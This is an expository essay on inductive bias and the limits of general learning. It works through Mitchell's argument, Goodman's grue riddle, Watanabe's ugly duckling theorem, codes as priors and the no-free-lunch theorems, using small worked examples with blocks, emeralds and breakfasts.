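# Inductive bias and the limits of general learning, in machines and in people

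## The argument and the terms it uses

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits its data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, but the idea applies to anything that draws conclusions about cases it has not observed. Philosophers and psychologists also use the term when discussing people. The idea is of wider interest because of the argument that needing such a preference limits what any one learner, including a human, can do.

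*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) describes a learner that has to work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. It could conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, or that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit what it has seen, but they disagree about a small blue sphere, which should stay put by the colour rule and roll off by the shape rule. Shape is what matters in this example, but the learner can't tell that from the two observations. A learner that correctly predicts the blue sphere will roll off does so because it already favoured shape over colour.

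### Five premises and two conclusions

The general argument runs as follows.

1. Data leave unseen cases open. Any finite set of observations is compatible with more than one answer about a case outside it.
2. A learner that answers must select. To say anything about the unseen case, it has to take one of the compatible answers over the others.
3. The selection encodes a pattern. Whatever settles the choice amounts to an expectation about how unseen cases relate to seen ones.
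4. Any pattern fits some domains and not others. There are ways the world could be in which the expectation holds, and ways in which it fails.
5. People are such learners.

- First conclusion, from premises 1 to 4: every learner's generality is bounded.
- Second conclusion, adding premise 5: so is that of people.

Few critics dispute premises 1 to 3. Critics of premise 4 argue that some patterns may suit every world worth considering, and critics of premise 5 argue that human thought may not be learning of this kind.

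To call every learner "bounded" here means that each one does badly in some situations where a different learner would do well. The failure then comes from a poor match between learner and situation, since the situation itself is not hopeless. This is a stronger claim than that learners can make mistakes, which everyone accepts. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) defend a claim this strong for formal learning rules, drawing on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about when one learner can beat another.

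Premise 3 applies even to a learner that tosses a coin over every unseen block. Such a learner ignores the data, which does no harm only in a world where earlier blocks carry no information about later ones, so it too is suited to a particular kind of world. Telling a learner to expect more of the same does not help, because the data always contain more than one pattern that could continue (colour and shape, in the case above). The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a sharper form of this difficulty as a riddle.

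### Learner, hypothesis class, prior, domain

A learner is anything that takes in observations and gives answers about cases it has not observed, such as a spam filter or a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. This definition is deliberately looser than the one the theorems require. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that the theorems concern rules that fully specify which conclusion follows from which data, not methods with irreducibly informal elements, and they allow that everyday human reasoning may be such a method. So anyone who wants the second conclusion has to argue for premise 5, because the mathematics does not establish it.

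A learning situation is one way the world could be, and it fixes the right answer for every case, seen and unseen. Suppose the blocks come in two sizes, two colours and two shapes, which makes eight kinds of block. Each kind is either stable or unstable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 learning situations.

The hypothesis class is the set of answers or rules that a learner can choose from. A learner that records only size and colour has four kinds of block to work with and 2⁴ = 16 rules. "Cubes are stable" is not one of them, so the learner cannot learn it, however many blocks it sees. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) describes this as a fundamental difficulty for the programs of its day, because a program with a fixed language cannot learn a concept that the language cannot describe.

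A prior is a weighting of hypotheses held before the data arrive. It is less strict than a hypothesis class, because a hypothesis with a small weight can still be chosen if enough evidence favours it, whereas one with zero weight is ruled out, as if it were outside the class. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, make the same distinction between two forms of inductive bias. An "absolute bias" is an assumption that the truth lies within some set, and a "relative bias" is an assumption that it more probably lies in one set than in another.

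A learner's domain is the set of situations in which its bias matches how things are. The situation where cubes stay and spheres roll is in the shape-minded learner's domain. If stability depended on colour, for example because someone had oiled the red blocks, the situation would be in the colour-minded learner's domain instead.

### Mitchell's argument

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave "bias" its standard meaning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which defines it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the observed instances. Gordon and Desjardins later widened the definition to include agreement with the instances. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful here because the question is what a learner needs beyond that agreement.

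Mitchell claimed that a learner with no bias can only repeat what it has seen. The eight kinds of block show why. The learner starts with all 256 possible labellings as its hypothesis class and no preference among them. Learning the labels of the small blue cube and the small red sphere eliminates every labelling that gets either one wrong, which leaves 64. The small blue sphere is stable in 32 of these and unstable in the other 32. The same even split holds for each of the other five kinds that the learner has not seen.

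More data do not help the learner label kinds of block it has not seen. After it has seen seven of the eight kinds, two labellings still fit, and they differ only on the eighth, so the learner can predict that label no better than it could before it saw any blocks. The textbook section *Limitations* gives the count for any number of features. With *m* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*m* kinds of case and 2^(2^*m*) labellings. Observing *n* different kinds settles *n* of the labels and leaves the rest open, so such a learner can at best memorize the cases it has seen.

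If the surviving hypotheses vote on an unseen case with equal weight, the result is always a tie. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would be a prior over the hypotheses, which is a kind of bias.

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces the subject with a spam filter that memorizes every e-mail its user has marked as spam. Memorizing is sometimes useful, because the filter will catch an exact repeat. But it has no basis for classifying a message that differs from all the stored ones by a single word until someone adds an assumption about which differences matter.

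Mitchell's argument shows only that a learner needs some bias, not which bias it should have. The bias can be weak, because any departure from the even split is enough.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Sometimes a person states a learner's bias explicitly. The clearest case is Bayesian learning, in which the user supplies a prior and the method revises it by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the method has no defined output without a prior, so the user must choose one. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs. They report that most practitioners choose one partly for ease of computation or for protection against the worst case. Even then, the prior is explicit, so a critic can inspect it and object to it.

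Other biases are implicit. They follow from how a learner is built or how it runs, and may never have been written down as assumptions. One source is the choice of features, as with the learner that records size and colour but not shape. Another is the order of search. Dietterich and Kong studied C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests. C4.5 considers small trees before large ones and stops once a tree classifies the training data correctly. This looks like a matter of procedure, but it amounts to a preference for simple rules.

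A stopping rule can matter just as much. Dietterich and Kong trained C4.5 on samples of 200 points from a problem with six classes separated by slanted lines, and the resulting trees misclassified 2,834 test points on average. When they required every end-point of the tree to hold at least 25 training examples, which forced the program to stop dividing the data early, the average rose to 4,476. This requirement contains no statement about the six classes, but it changed the program's conclusions about unseen points, as a new prior would have.

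Architecture, the fixed structure of a learner, can carry a bias that the learner cannot detect by reflection. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives an example from vision science. Most people who look at a suitably shaded circle on a flat page see a bump or a hollow. The image on the retina is compatible with either, and also with a flat page, but the visual system interprets the shading as if light came from above. People learn this from experiments, not introspection. The assumption usually holds on the Earth's surface, but Johnson notes that the opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea creature living over glowing cracks in the sea floor.

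Letting the learner find its own bias is a natural response and can be very useful in practice, but it does not avoid premise 3, because the whole system still turns data into answers and still favours some continuations over others. Some programs already do this, and Gordon and Desjardins set out a framework for them with three tiers, from lowest to highest: a search among hypotheses, a search among biases, and a search among ways of searching for biases. They also note that a system that shifts its bias is itself just another bias.

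### Two other uses of the word

Statisticians use "bias" for systematic error. To define it at a point *x*, Dietterich and Kong imagine training a learner separately on many samples of the same size and averaging the resulting predictions at *x*. The statistical bias is this average, f̄(*x*), minus the true value, f(*x*). A learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave will miss the bumps whichever sample it is trained on. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from f̄(*x*), and the expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

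Statistical bias therefore depends on the learner, the problem and the sample size, while a learner keeps the same inductive bias from one problem to the next. C4.5, for example, had the same inductive bias on two problems but very different statistical bias. Its tests compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so it draws boundaries parallel to the axes. Dietterich and Kong count a classification error as systematic when more than half of the training samples lead to it. On a problem whose true boundaries were parallel to the axes, C4.5 averaged 17 errors, none of them systematic. On the six-class problem with slanted boundaries, 1,788 of its 2,834 errors were systematic. A learner can have an inductive bias and still show no statistical bias, which is a sign that its inductive bias suited the problem.

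Psychologists mostly use "bias" to mean an error of judgment. Johnson traces this usage to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described biases as systematic errors that conflict with traditional standards of rationality. One of their examples is judging how probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such shortcuts are often adaptive and can do as well as more deliberate methods. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so error is part of his definition. Johnson prefers a neutral definition close to Mitchell's, in which a bias is what resolves the uncertainty when evidence fits several conclusions.

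Kelly's reply to critics, *In Defense of Bias*, objects that many standard cases of bias do not involve underdetermined evidence. This seems right about some of them. A person who ignores clear evidence because it is unwelcome is biased in the ordinary sense, even though the evidence settles the question. But the objection concerns the best account of the everyday word "bias". The five premises need only bias in a narrower sense, a factor that settles a choice the data leave open, and Kelly's cases are not evidence against the existence of such a factor.

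Antony (2022) argues in *The Importance of Being Partial* that when human biases are bad, it is because they are operating in the wrong contexts. On this view, some errors of judgment would be inductive biases operating outside their domain, as when the visual system sees depth in a flat page.

### How the argument differs from Hume's problem

David Hume raised the problem of induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in the *Enquiry* of 1748. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning supports this inference. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, the inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and there are only two ways to argue for that principle. One is pure reasoning, which fails because a change in the course of nature involves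 no contradiction. The other is reasoning from experience, which fails because all such reasoning already relies on the principle. Hume concluded that these expectations come from custom, or habit, rather than from reason.

Hume asked what justifies induction. The argument in five premises is about what any induction must contain, and it would hold even if someone answered Hume. A justification would show that a learner's pattern was a good one, but the learner would still have needed a pattern. Antony reads Hume's custom this way, as an ingrained cognitive bias that people cannot do without and whose only defence is that things seem to go well when they follow it.

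The argument also assumes less than Hume did. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a criticism by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of inferring "there is some assumption that every induction needs" from "every induction needs some assumption". Premise 3 requires only the weaker claim, that every induction needs some assumption, so different learners, or one learner on different occasions, may rely on different assumptions. A single principle that nature is uniform would not be enough to make predictions anyway. Someone certain of it would still not know whether the small blue sphere will roll, since the colour rule and the shape rule are equally uniform.

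## How a choice of representation already encodes a pattern

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the rule "expect the pattern to continue" gives opposite predictions from the same observations, depending on the vocabulary used to record them. The rule can look neutral, so his "new riddle of induction", set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), is a good test of premise 3, the claim that a selection encodes a pattern even when nobody has stated one.

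### Green and grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the riddle with a simpler puzzle. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. The two generalizations have the same form, so the difference must come from something else.

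Now suppose that a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and all of them were green. Goodman's riddle needs two new words:

- An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examined it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody did.
- An object is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examined it before *t*, or if it is green and nobody did.

Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is both green and grue. If she records them as green and expects the pattern to continue, she will predict that the first emerald she examines after *t* will be green. If she records them as grue, the same reasoning will lead her to predict that it will be grue, which for a stone that nobody examined before *t* means blue. The second prediction could come true without any emerald changing colour, if the unexamined ones were blue all along.

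Both notebooks are accurate and the rule is the same, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of words. One could define infinitely many rivals to "green" this way.

Whether a definition mentions a date depends on the words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions one if we start with "green" and "blue". For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is grue and someone examined it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody did, so the date appears in the definition of "green" instead. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can separate them. This answers the obvious complaint that "grue" has a date in its definition. Rudolf Carnap made a complaint of this kind in 1947, when he tentatively proposed that purely qualitative properties can be projected onto new cases and purely positional ones cannot.

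Richard Swinburne looked for the asymmetry between "green" and "grue" in how people apply the words. People can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but they can't tell that it is grue. This difference probably explains part of why "grue" seems so odd, but it depends on human eyes. An instrument that combined a colour sensor with a clock could show a "grue" light directly, and its user would then need the date to work out whether the stone was green. Swinburne's test favours "green" for creatures with human senses, so it describes a human bias and does not remove the need for one.

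Goodman's own solution relies on which words people have used in past predictions. They have used "green" in many and "grue" in hardly any, and he called this kind of track record *entrenchment*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a hypothesis as projectible if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to check, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by a better entrenched one. If two conflicting hypotheses both meet the first three conditions and neither overrides the other, neither is projectible. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older one that it derives from, so hypotheses that use new scientific terms can also be projectible.

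Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that Goodman's appeal to entrenchment is an inadequate solution. One worry is that entrenchment depends on which words speakers have used, so the same rules would give the opposite verdict in a community that had always used "grue". Goodman could accept that, because he wanted to explain how people do choose their predicates and thought that no deeper justification was available.

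A more ambitious reply appeals to natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. W. V. Quine held that green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not. Chemistry seems to support this, because emeralds owe their colour to traces of chromium or vanadium, and the date on which someone first looks at a stone does not affect it. So "green" may well be the better word. But chemists also did their experiments before *t*, and every law they state about chromium has a grue-like counterpart that fits the same experiments. If nature has kinds, a learner whose vocabulary matches them will do better than one whose vocabulary does not, which is compatible with Premise 3. The reply gives a reason to think that some biases are better than others, but it does not give a learner a way to find the right words from the data alone.

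### Three blocks and eight predicates

Quine connected kinds with similarity. Two green emeralds, for example, are more alike than a green one and a blue one. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that some cases are more alike than others only if some predicates count for more than others. Treating each unseen case like the most similar case already seen therefore doesn't avoid the choice of a vocabulary. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that, if all predicates count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

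An example with three blocks shows how a choice of representation already encodes a pattern. The small blue cube stayed put, the small red sphere rolled off, and the learner has not yet tested the small blue sphere. A predicate is either true or false of each block, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to divide them, and each can be described in English.

| Predicate | Blue cube | Red sphere | Blue sphere |
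|---|---|---|---|
| large | no | no | no |
| a cube | yes | no | no |
| red | no | yes | no |
| blue and a sphere | no | no | yes |
| blue | yes | no | yes |
| a sphere | no | yes | yes |
| red or a cube, but not both | yes | yes | no |
| small | yes | yes | yes |

All three blocks share the predicate "small", and each pair shares exactly one other. The blue cube and the blue sphere share "blue", the two spheres share "a sphere", and the blue cube and the red sphere share "red or a cube, but not both". A learner that counts all eight predicates equally therefore has no reason to treat the blue sphere like one tested block rather than the other.

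With *n* objects there are 2^*n* predicates. For any two of the objects, 2^(*n*−2) predicates are true of both, because such a predicate can be either true or false of each of the other *n* − 2 objects. The same number are false of both, so any two objects agree on exactly half of all predicates.

People do not notice this tie because they do not count all eight predicates. They ignore "red or a cube, but not both", and without it the blue cube and the red sphere have only one predicate in common. The blue sphere still has as much in common with the blue cube as with the red sphere, so a further weighting has to break that tie. If "a sphere" counts three times as much as any other predicate, the two spheres have a shared weight of 4 and the two blue blocks a shared weight of 2, so the learner should expect the blue sphere to roll. Tripling "blue" instead would reverse the prediction.

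Ignoring a predicate because it looks odd is itself a choice of vocabulary. For speakers with a single word for "red or a cube, but not both", "sphere" would be the contrived term. They would have to define spheres as the red things their word applies to and the blue things it doesn't. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one type of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald count his earlier ugly duckling theorem as a precursor of one of the no-free-lunch results.

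A learner that works from a short list of features is still weighting predicates, because it gives every predicate missing from the list a weight of zero.

### Codes as priors

Codes make it possible to measure such a preference in bits. A code assigns a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, to each thing to be described. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, by Peter Grünwald, gives the example of three symbols *a*, *b* and *c* with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. This code is *prefix-free*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can divide any message into codewords without commas. If the codewords were instead 0, 10 and 01, the message 010 could mean either *ab* or *ca*.

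Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality makes the scarcity exact. If a prefix-free code has codewords of lengths L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + 2^(−L₃) + … ≤ 1.

The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats each codeword as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. The codeword 0 takes up all the numbers whose binary expansion begins with 0, which is the first half of the line. The codeword 10 takes up the third quarter and 11 the last. A codeword of L bits takes up a stretch of length 2^(−L). Two stretches overlap only if one codeword begins with the other, so the stretches in a prefix-free code are all separate and their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given any codeword lengths whose stretches total at most 1, one can cut those stretches from the left end of the line, largest first, and read off the codewords of a prefix-free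 code.

The terms of this sum behave like probabilities, since none is negative and they add up to at most 1. (If they add up to less, the remainder is probability assigned to no outcome.) So a code that describes something in L bits acts like a prior that gives it probability 2^(−L). Conversely, for any probability distribution there is a prefix-free code in which something with probability *p* has a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, rounded up. A code whose codewords all have the same length corresponds to equal probabilities.

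A learner that chooses the shortest description consistent with its data is choosing the hypothesis with the highest prior among those that fit. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a measure of length as a built-in preference. They show that the ordinary hypothesis class is a special case, in which everything outside the class has infinite length and so a prior of zero. Like any prior, a preference for short descriptions need not express a belief. Grünwald's tutorial presents it as a strategy that can be useful even when the environment is not simple.

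A prefix-free code can shorten at most one in 1,024 of all *n*-bit strings by ten bits or more. In any such code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. A string shortened by at least ten bits has a codeword of at most *n* − 10 bits, which adds at least 2^(−(*n*−10)) to the sum. So at most 2^(*n*−10) of the 2^*n* strings can be shortened this much.

The emeralds show how a code that shortens one kind of data lengthens another. A gemologist records 20 emeralds, ten examined before *t* and ten after, writing 0 for green and 1 for blue. Uncompressed, the record takes 20 bits. The gemologist then encodes it two stones at a time, with 0 for the pair 00, 10 for 01, 110 for 10 and 111 for 11. A second gemologist uses the same code but writes 0 for grue and 1 for bleen.

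| Colours of the 20 emeralds | Bits, using green and blue | Bits, using grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green throughout | 10 | 20 |
| Green before *t*, blue after | 20 | 10 |
| Blue throughout | 30 | 20 |
| Blue before *t*, green after | 20 | 30 |

After ten green stones, the first two rows both fit the data. For the first gemologist, "green throughout" is ten bits shorter than its rival, which is equivalent to a prior favouring it by 1,024 to 1. For the second gemologist, the same odds favour blue. The code shortens some records but lengthens others, and both gemologists need 30 bits for a record that would take 20 without it. Over all 2²⁰ possible records the code averages 22.5 bits, and no prefix-free code can average less than 20.

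Something similar happens to language models, which generate text piece by piece. Yang and colleagues studied problems with nested parts, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One model reads all the working written so far at every step. The other, which they call recursive, starts a fresh text for each part, solves it there and passes back only the answer. Their analysis gives both models the same examples, correct answers and measure of simplicity, so they differ only in what they read.

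On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, the model that reads everything needed more examples than the recursive model to reach the same accuracy. When the working was modestly longer than in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues trace the failure to shortcuts. For example, if an intermediate value equals the final answer in every training problem, "copy that value" is a short rule that fits them all. The model that reads everything can also represent the correct rule at little extra length, but a preference for short descriptions selects the shortcut if it is shorter still. Like grue and green, the two rules agree on every case so far and differ later. The recursive model cannot learn this shortcut when it does not see the intermediate value.

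### Whether premise 3 is trivial

The link between codes and priors also raises an objection. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because the matching code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. They conclude that "simplicity" appears to be a catch-all term for any possible preference. One could say the same about "encodes a pattern". Sterkenburg and Grünwald's learning rules include one that always gives the same answer and an "anti-inductive" one that responds to two bad breakfasts by predicting a good one. By the standard of premise 3, both encode a pattern. If every possible procedure encodes a pattern, it is not clear what we learn about a particular procedure from being told that it does.

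Part of this is right. Premise 3 does not separate good learners from bad ones, or even from procedures that ignore their data. The word "pattern" may also suggest more structure than a learner has. A learner could be an enormous table with a random answer for each possible set of observations, and there might be no shorter way to describe its expectations than to print the table. So premise 3 should not be read as the claim that every learner contains an assumption that fits in a sentence. The rest of the argument does not need that claim, since a random table also gives right answers in some situations and wrong ones in others.

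The objection would be more damaging if people could choose the pattern after seeing what happened. Grünwald makes a similar point about codes. Anyone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that writes it as a single 1, so that saving isn't evidence of a regularity. But if the code is fixed in advance, the probability that it shortens a series of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A saving that large would be strong evidence that the data had a regularity that suited the code.

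The pattern that a learner encodes is fixed before the outcome is known. An investigator can recover it from the learner's preferences by giving the learner some data, asking about an unseen case, noting which of the answers compatible with the data it gives, and repeating this with other data. If the learner answers with probabilities, the ratio between them measures the strength of the preference, and a ratio of 1,024 to 1 corresponds to ten bits. Two investigators who tested the same fixed procedure on every possible case would get the same table of preferences, even if they described it in different words.

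In practice, someone studying a learner could test only some cases, so their conclusion about its bias would itself be an induction with its own bias. This is a minor problem for a short program, which they could read, but a serious one when the learner is a person.

Premise 3 also avoids being empty because the pattern can be wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that uses the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict where it takes 0. The natural guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0. But *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 also fits all three observations, and it gives 9.

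Belonging to a small hypothesis class does not favor the natural guess over the cubic. The natural guess is one of the 361 functions of the form *ax* + *b*, but the cubic belongs to a class of the same size, the functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. Each class contains exactly one function that fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second class from the cubic they wanted it to contain, but they point out that the two cases are formally symmetrical without the intuitive preference for straight lines. A learner committed in advance to either class does well if the true function is in that class and badly if it is the other learner's function. The two learners predict different values at 0, so observing the function's value there would prove at least one of them wrong.

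## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The learner that favours straight lines and the one that favours cubics each do well where the other fails. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this kind of trade-off to all learners. Some of the theorems compare learners by their average performance over every learning situation. Others show that each learner fails in some situation where another succeeds. Readers can work through small examples of both kinds by hand.

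### Three days of breakfast

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only data are the results of earlier mornings. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A predictor needs one guess for the first day, when there is no record yet, one for each of the two possible records on the second day (T and N), and one for each of the four on the third (TT, TN, NT and NN). That makes seven guesses, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible predictors.

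The table shows how many mistakes three of them make. "Always T" ignores the data. The other two guess T on the first day. After that, one guesses the previous day's result and the other guesses the opposite.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
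| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, though in a different order. So each predictor's error (the share of its predictions that are wrong) is 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. Its average error over the eight histories is 1/2.

The other 125 predictors have the same distribution of errors. For any predictor, exactly one history produces a given string of rights and wrongs, such as right, wrong, right. The predictor's first guess is fixed, so "right" determines what happened on the first day. That result fixes the second guess, so "wrong" determines what happened on the second day. The third day follows in the same way. The eight histories therefore match the eight strings of rights and wrongs one to one for every predictor.

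If a prediction's error is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome, hedging does not change the average error. A predictor that always gives 50% has an error of 1/2 in all eight histories. More cautious predictors have very low or very high error in fewer histories.

### Eight cases with six seen

Most of the theorems about learning concern classification, in which a learner sees some labelled cases and has to label the rest. Suppose a learner has seen whether six of the eight kinds of block are stable, but hasn't seen the small blue sphere or the large red cube. Only four of the 256 learning situations fit its data. Whatever method it uses, it ends up with one of four guesses about the two unseen kinds, and the table shows what share of those two kinds each guess gets wrong.

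| Guess | Truth: both stable | Truth: only the sphere | Truth: only the cube | Truth: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stable | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the sphere | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the cube | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every row averages 1/2. The learner may have a sensible reason for its guess, for example that every cube so far was stable, but the reason only determines which row the guess is in.

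Responding differently to different data doesn't lower a learner's average error. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the six kinds it has seen. For each of them, the four ways to label the two unseen kinds give it an average error of 1/2, so its average error over all 256 situations is also 1/2.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the count for functions on any finite set. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* of the inputs. Each of the *n* − *m* unseen inputs could have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data. If we fix the output for one unseen input, the other *n* − *m* − 1 can still have any output, so *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these functions give that output for that input. This number is the same for every output, so any guess about an unseen input is right for one in *k* of the functions that fit.

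In the example with the numbers from 0 to 18, 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. Each of the 19 possible answers at 0 is correct for about 15 quintillion of them.

Testing guesses on held-out data does not get around this limit. A learner could pick a function at random from those that fit its training data, check it against some held-out cases, and repeat until one passed. This procedure makes the held-out cases part of the training data, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the resulting function is still equally likely to give any output on the remaining cases. A similar counting argument applies to a learner that uses earlier problems to decide what to expect from new ones.

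### The theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer

In many real problems, the recorded features do not settle the answer. Two small blue cubes might behave differently because the table is uneven. The general theorem allows for this by letting a learning situation fix only a probability, *p*ₓ, that the right answer for case *x* is "yes". The uniform average then treats every value of *p*ₓ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each case. On that average, every learner has the same expected error on unseen cases:

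E[error on unseen cases] = 1/2.

The reason is much the same as for the blocks. At an unseen case, "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*ₓ and "no" is wrong with probability *p*ₓ. Both probabilities average 1/2 as *p*ₓ runs from 0 to 1. The data carry no information about *p*ₓ because the average treats each case separately. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result holds however common or rare the cases are.

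Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, presents the result as a conservation law. A learner that beats chance in some situations must fall short of it by an equal amount in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares learners in pairs. For any learners A and B, there are "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error on unseen cases as targets on which B does. (A target is the true relation between cases and answers.)

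"As many" is in quotation marks because each win is weighted by its size, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains. In the breakfast table, "always T" makes fewer mistakes than "same as yesterday" in three histories (TNT, NTT and NTN) and more in only two (TNN and NNN). Their total mistakes are still equal because "always T" makes two extra mistakes in NNN.

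Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The user sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest and counts its mistakes on the part set aside. After repeating this with different parts, the user picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the candidate with the most. Once the list of candidates is fixed, both procedures are rules that turn data into conclusions, so the theorem applies to both and they have the same average error. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation does better, but the theorem guarantees that such targets exist. He also observes that scientists hardly ever dispute the preference for cross-validation, although nobody has managed to state formally the assumption about the world that would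 justify it.

The theorem depends on three conditions:

- Only unseen cases count. If the seen cases counted too, a learner that memorized six kinds of block and guessed the other two would average one mistake in eight, while one that contradicted everything it had seen would average seven. Learning theorists usually do include the seen cases, but often this makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples. The two ways of measuring expected error then differ by less than about one in a million.
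- The measure of error has to be of the right kind, such as a count of wrong answers. With squared error, the breakfast predictor that always gives 50% scores 1/4 every day, while any predictor that is always certain averages 1/2. So hedging wins, even though the hedger has learned nothing.
- The average gives every situation equal weight. Critics reply, as in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, that this is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert's own view is that the uniform average is a tool for proving results and not a belief about the world.

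### Search, and the fit between algorithm and problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a parallel theorem about search, the task of finding a low (or high) value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. A search algorithm uses the points tried so far, and their values, to choose a new point. They showed that all such algorithms have the same average performance over all possible functions, on any measure that depends only on the values found. When the goal is a high value, an algorithm that climbs therefore does no better on average than one that descends or moves at random.

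A small example shows why. Suppose there are ten locations, each either high or low, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible landscapes. Take any algorithm and any sequence of four results, such as high, high, low, high. The algorithm always starts at the same location, so that location must be high. This result leads it to a particular second location, which must also be high, and so on. The sequence fixes four locations and leaves six open, so exactly 2⁶ = 64 landscapes produce it. Another algorithm may get the same sequence from different landscapes, but there will also be 64 of them.

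The theorem assumes that the sets of points and values are finite. It counts only visits to new points, so it leaves out any time an algorithm wastes by returning to old ones. It also ignores computing time and excludes methods such as branch and bound, which use the values of partial solutions.

Algorithms can also perform equally well on average over some smaller sets of functions. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes a sharper result from Igel and Toussaint (2003). All algorithms have equal average performance over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. For example, the ten landscapes with exactly one low location form such a set. Any algorithm that never revisits a location will find the low one on its first try in one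 landscape, on its second try in another, and so on, for an average of 5.5 tries. Sets closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all possible sets of functions.

Both theorems follow from a formula that also covers averages that are not uniform. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that the world presents problem *f*. Then

expected performance = the sum, over all problems *f*, of *P*(*f*) × (the algorithm's performance on *f*).

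This is an inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in two lists. One list describes only the world and the other only the algorithm. Performance therefore depends on how well the lists match, which Wolpert and Macready describe geometrically as how "aligned" the algorithm is with the distribution of problems. Wolpert gives a similar formula for learning, in which the match is between the learner's guesses and the probabilities of the targets given the data.

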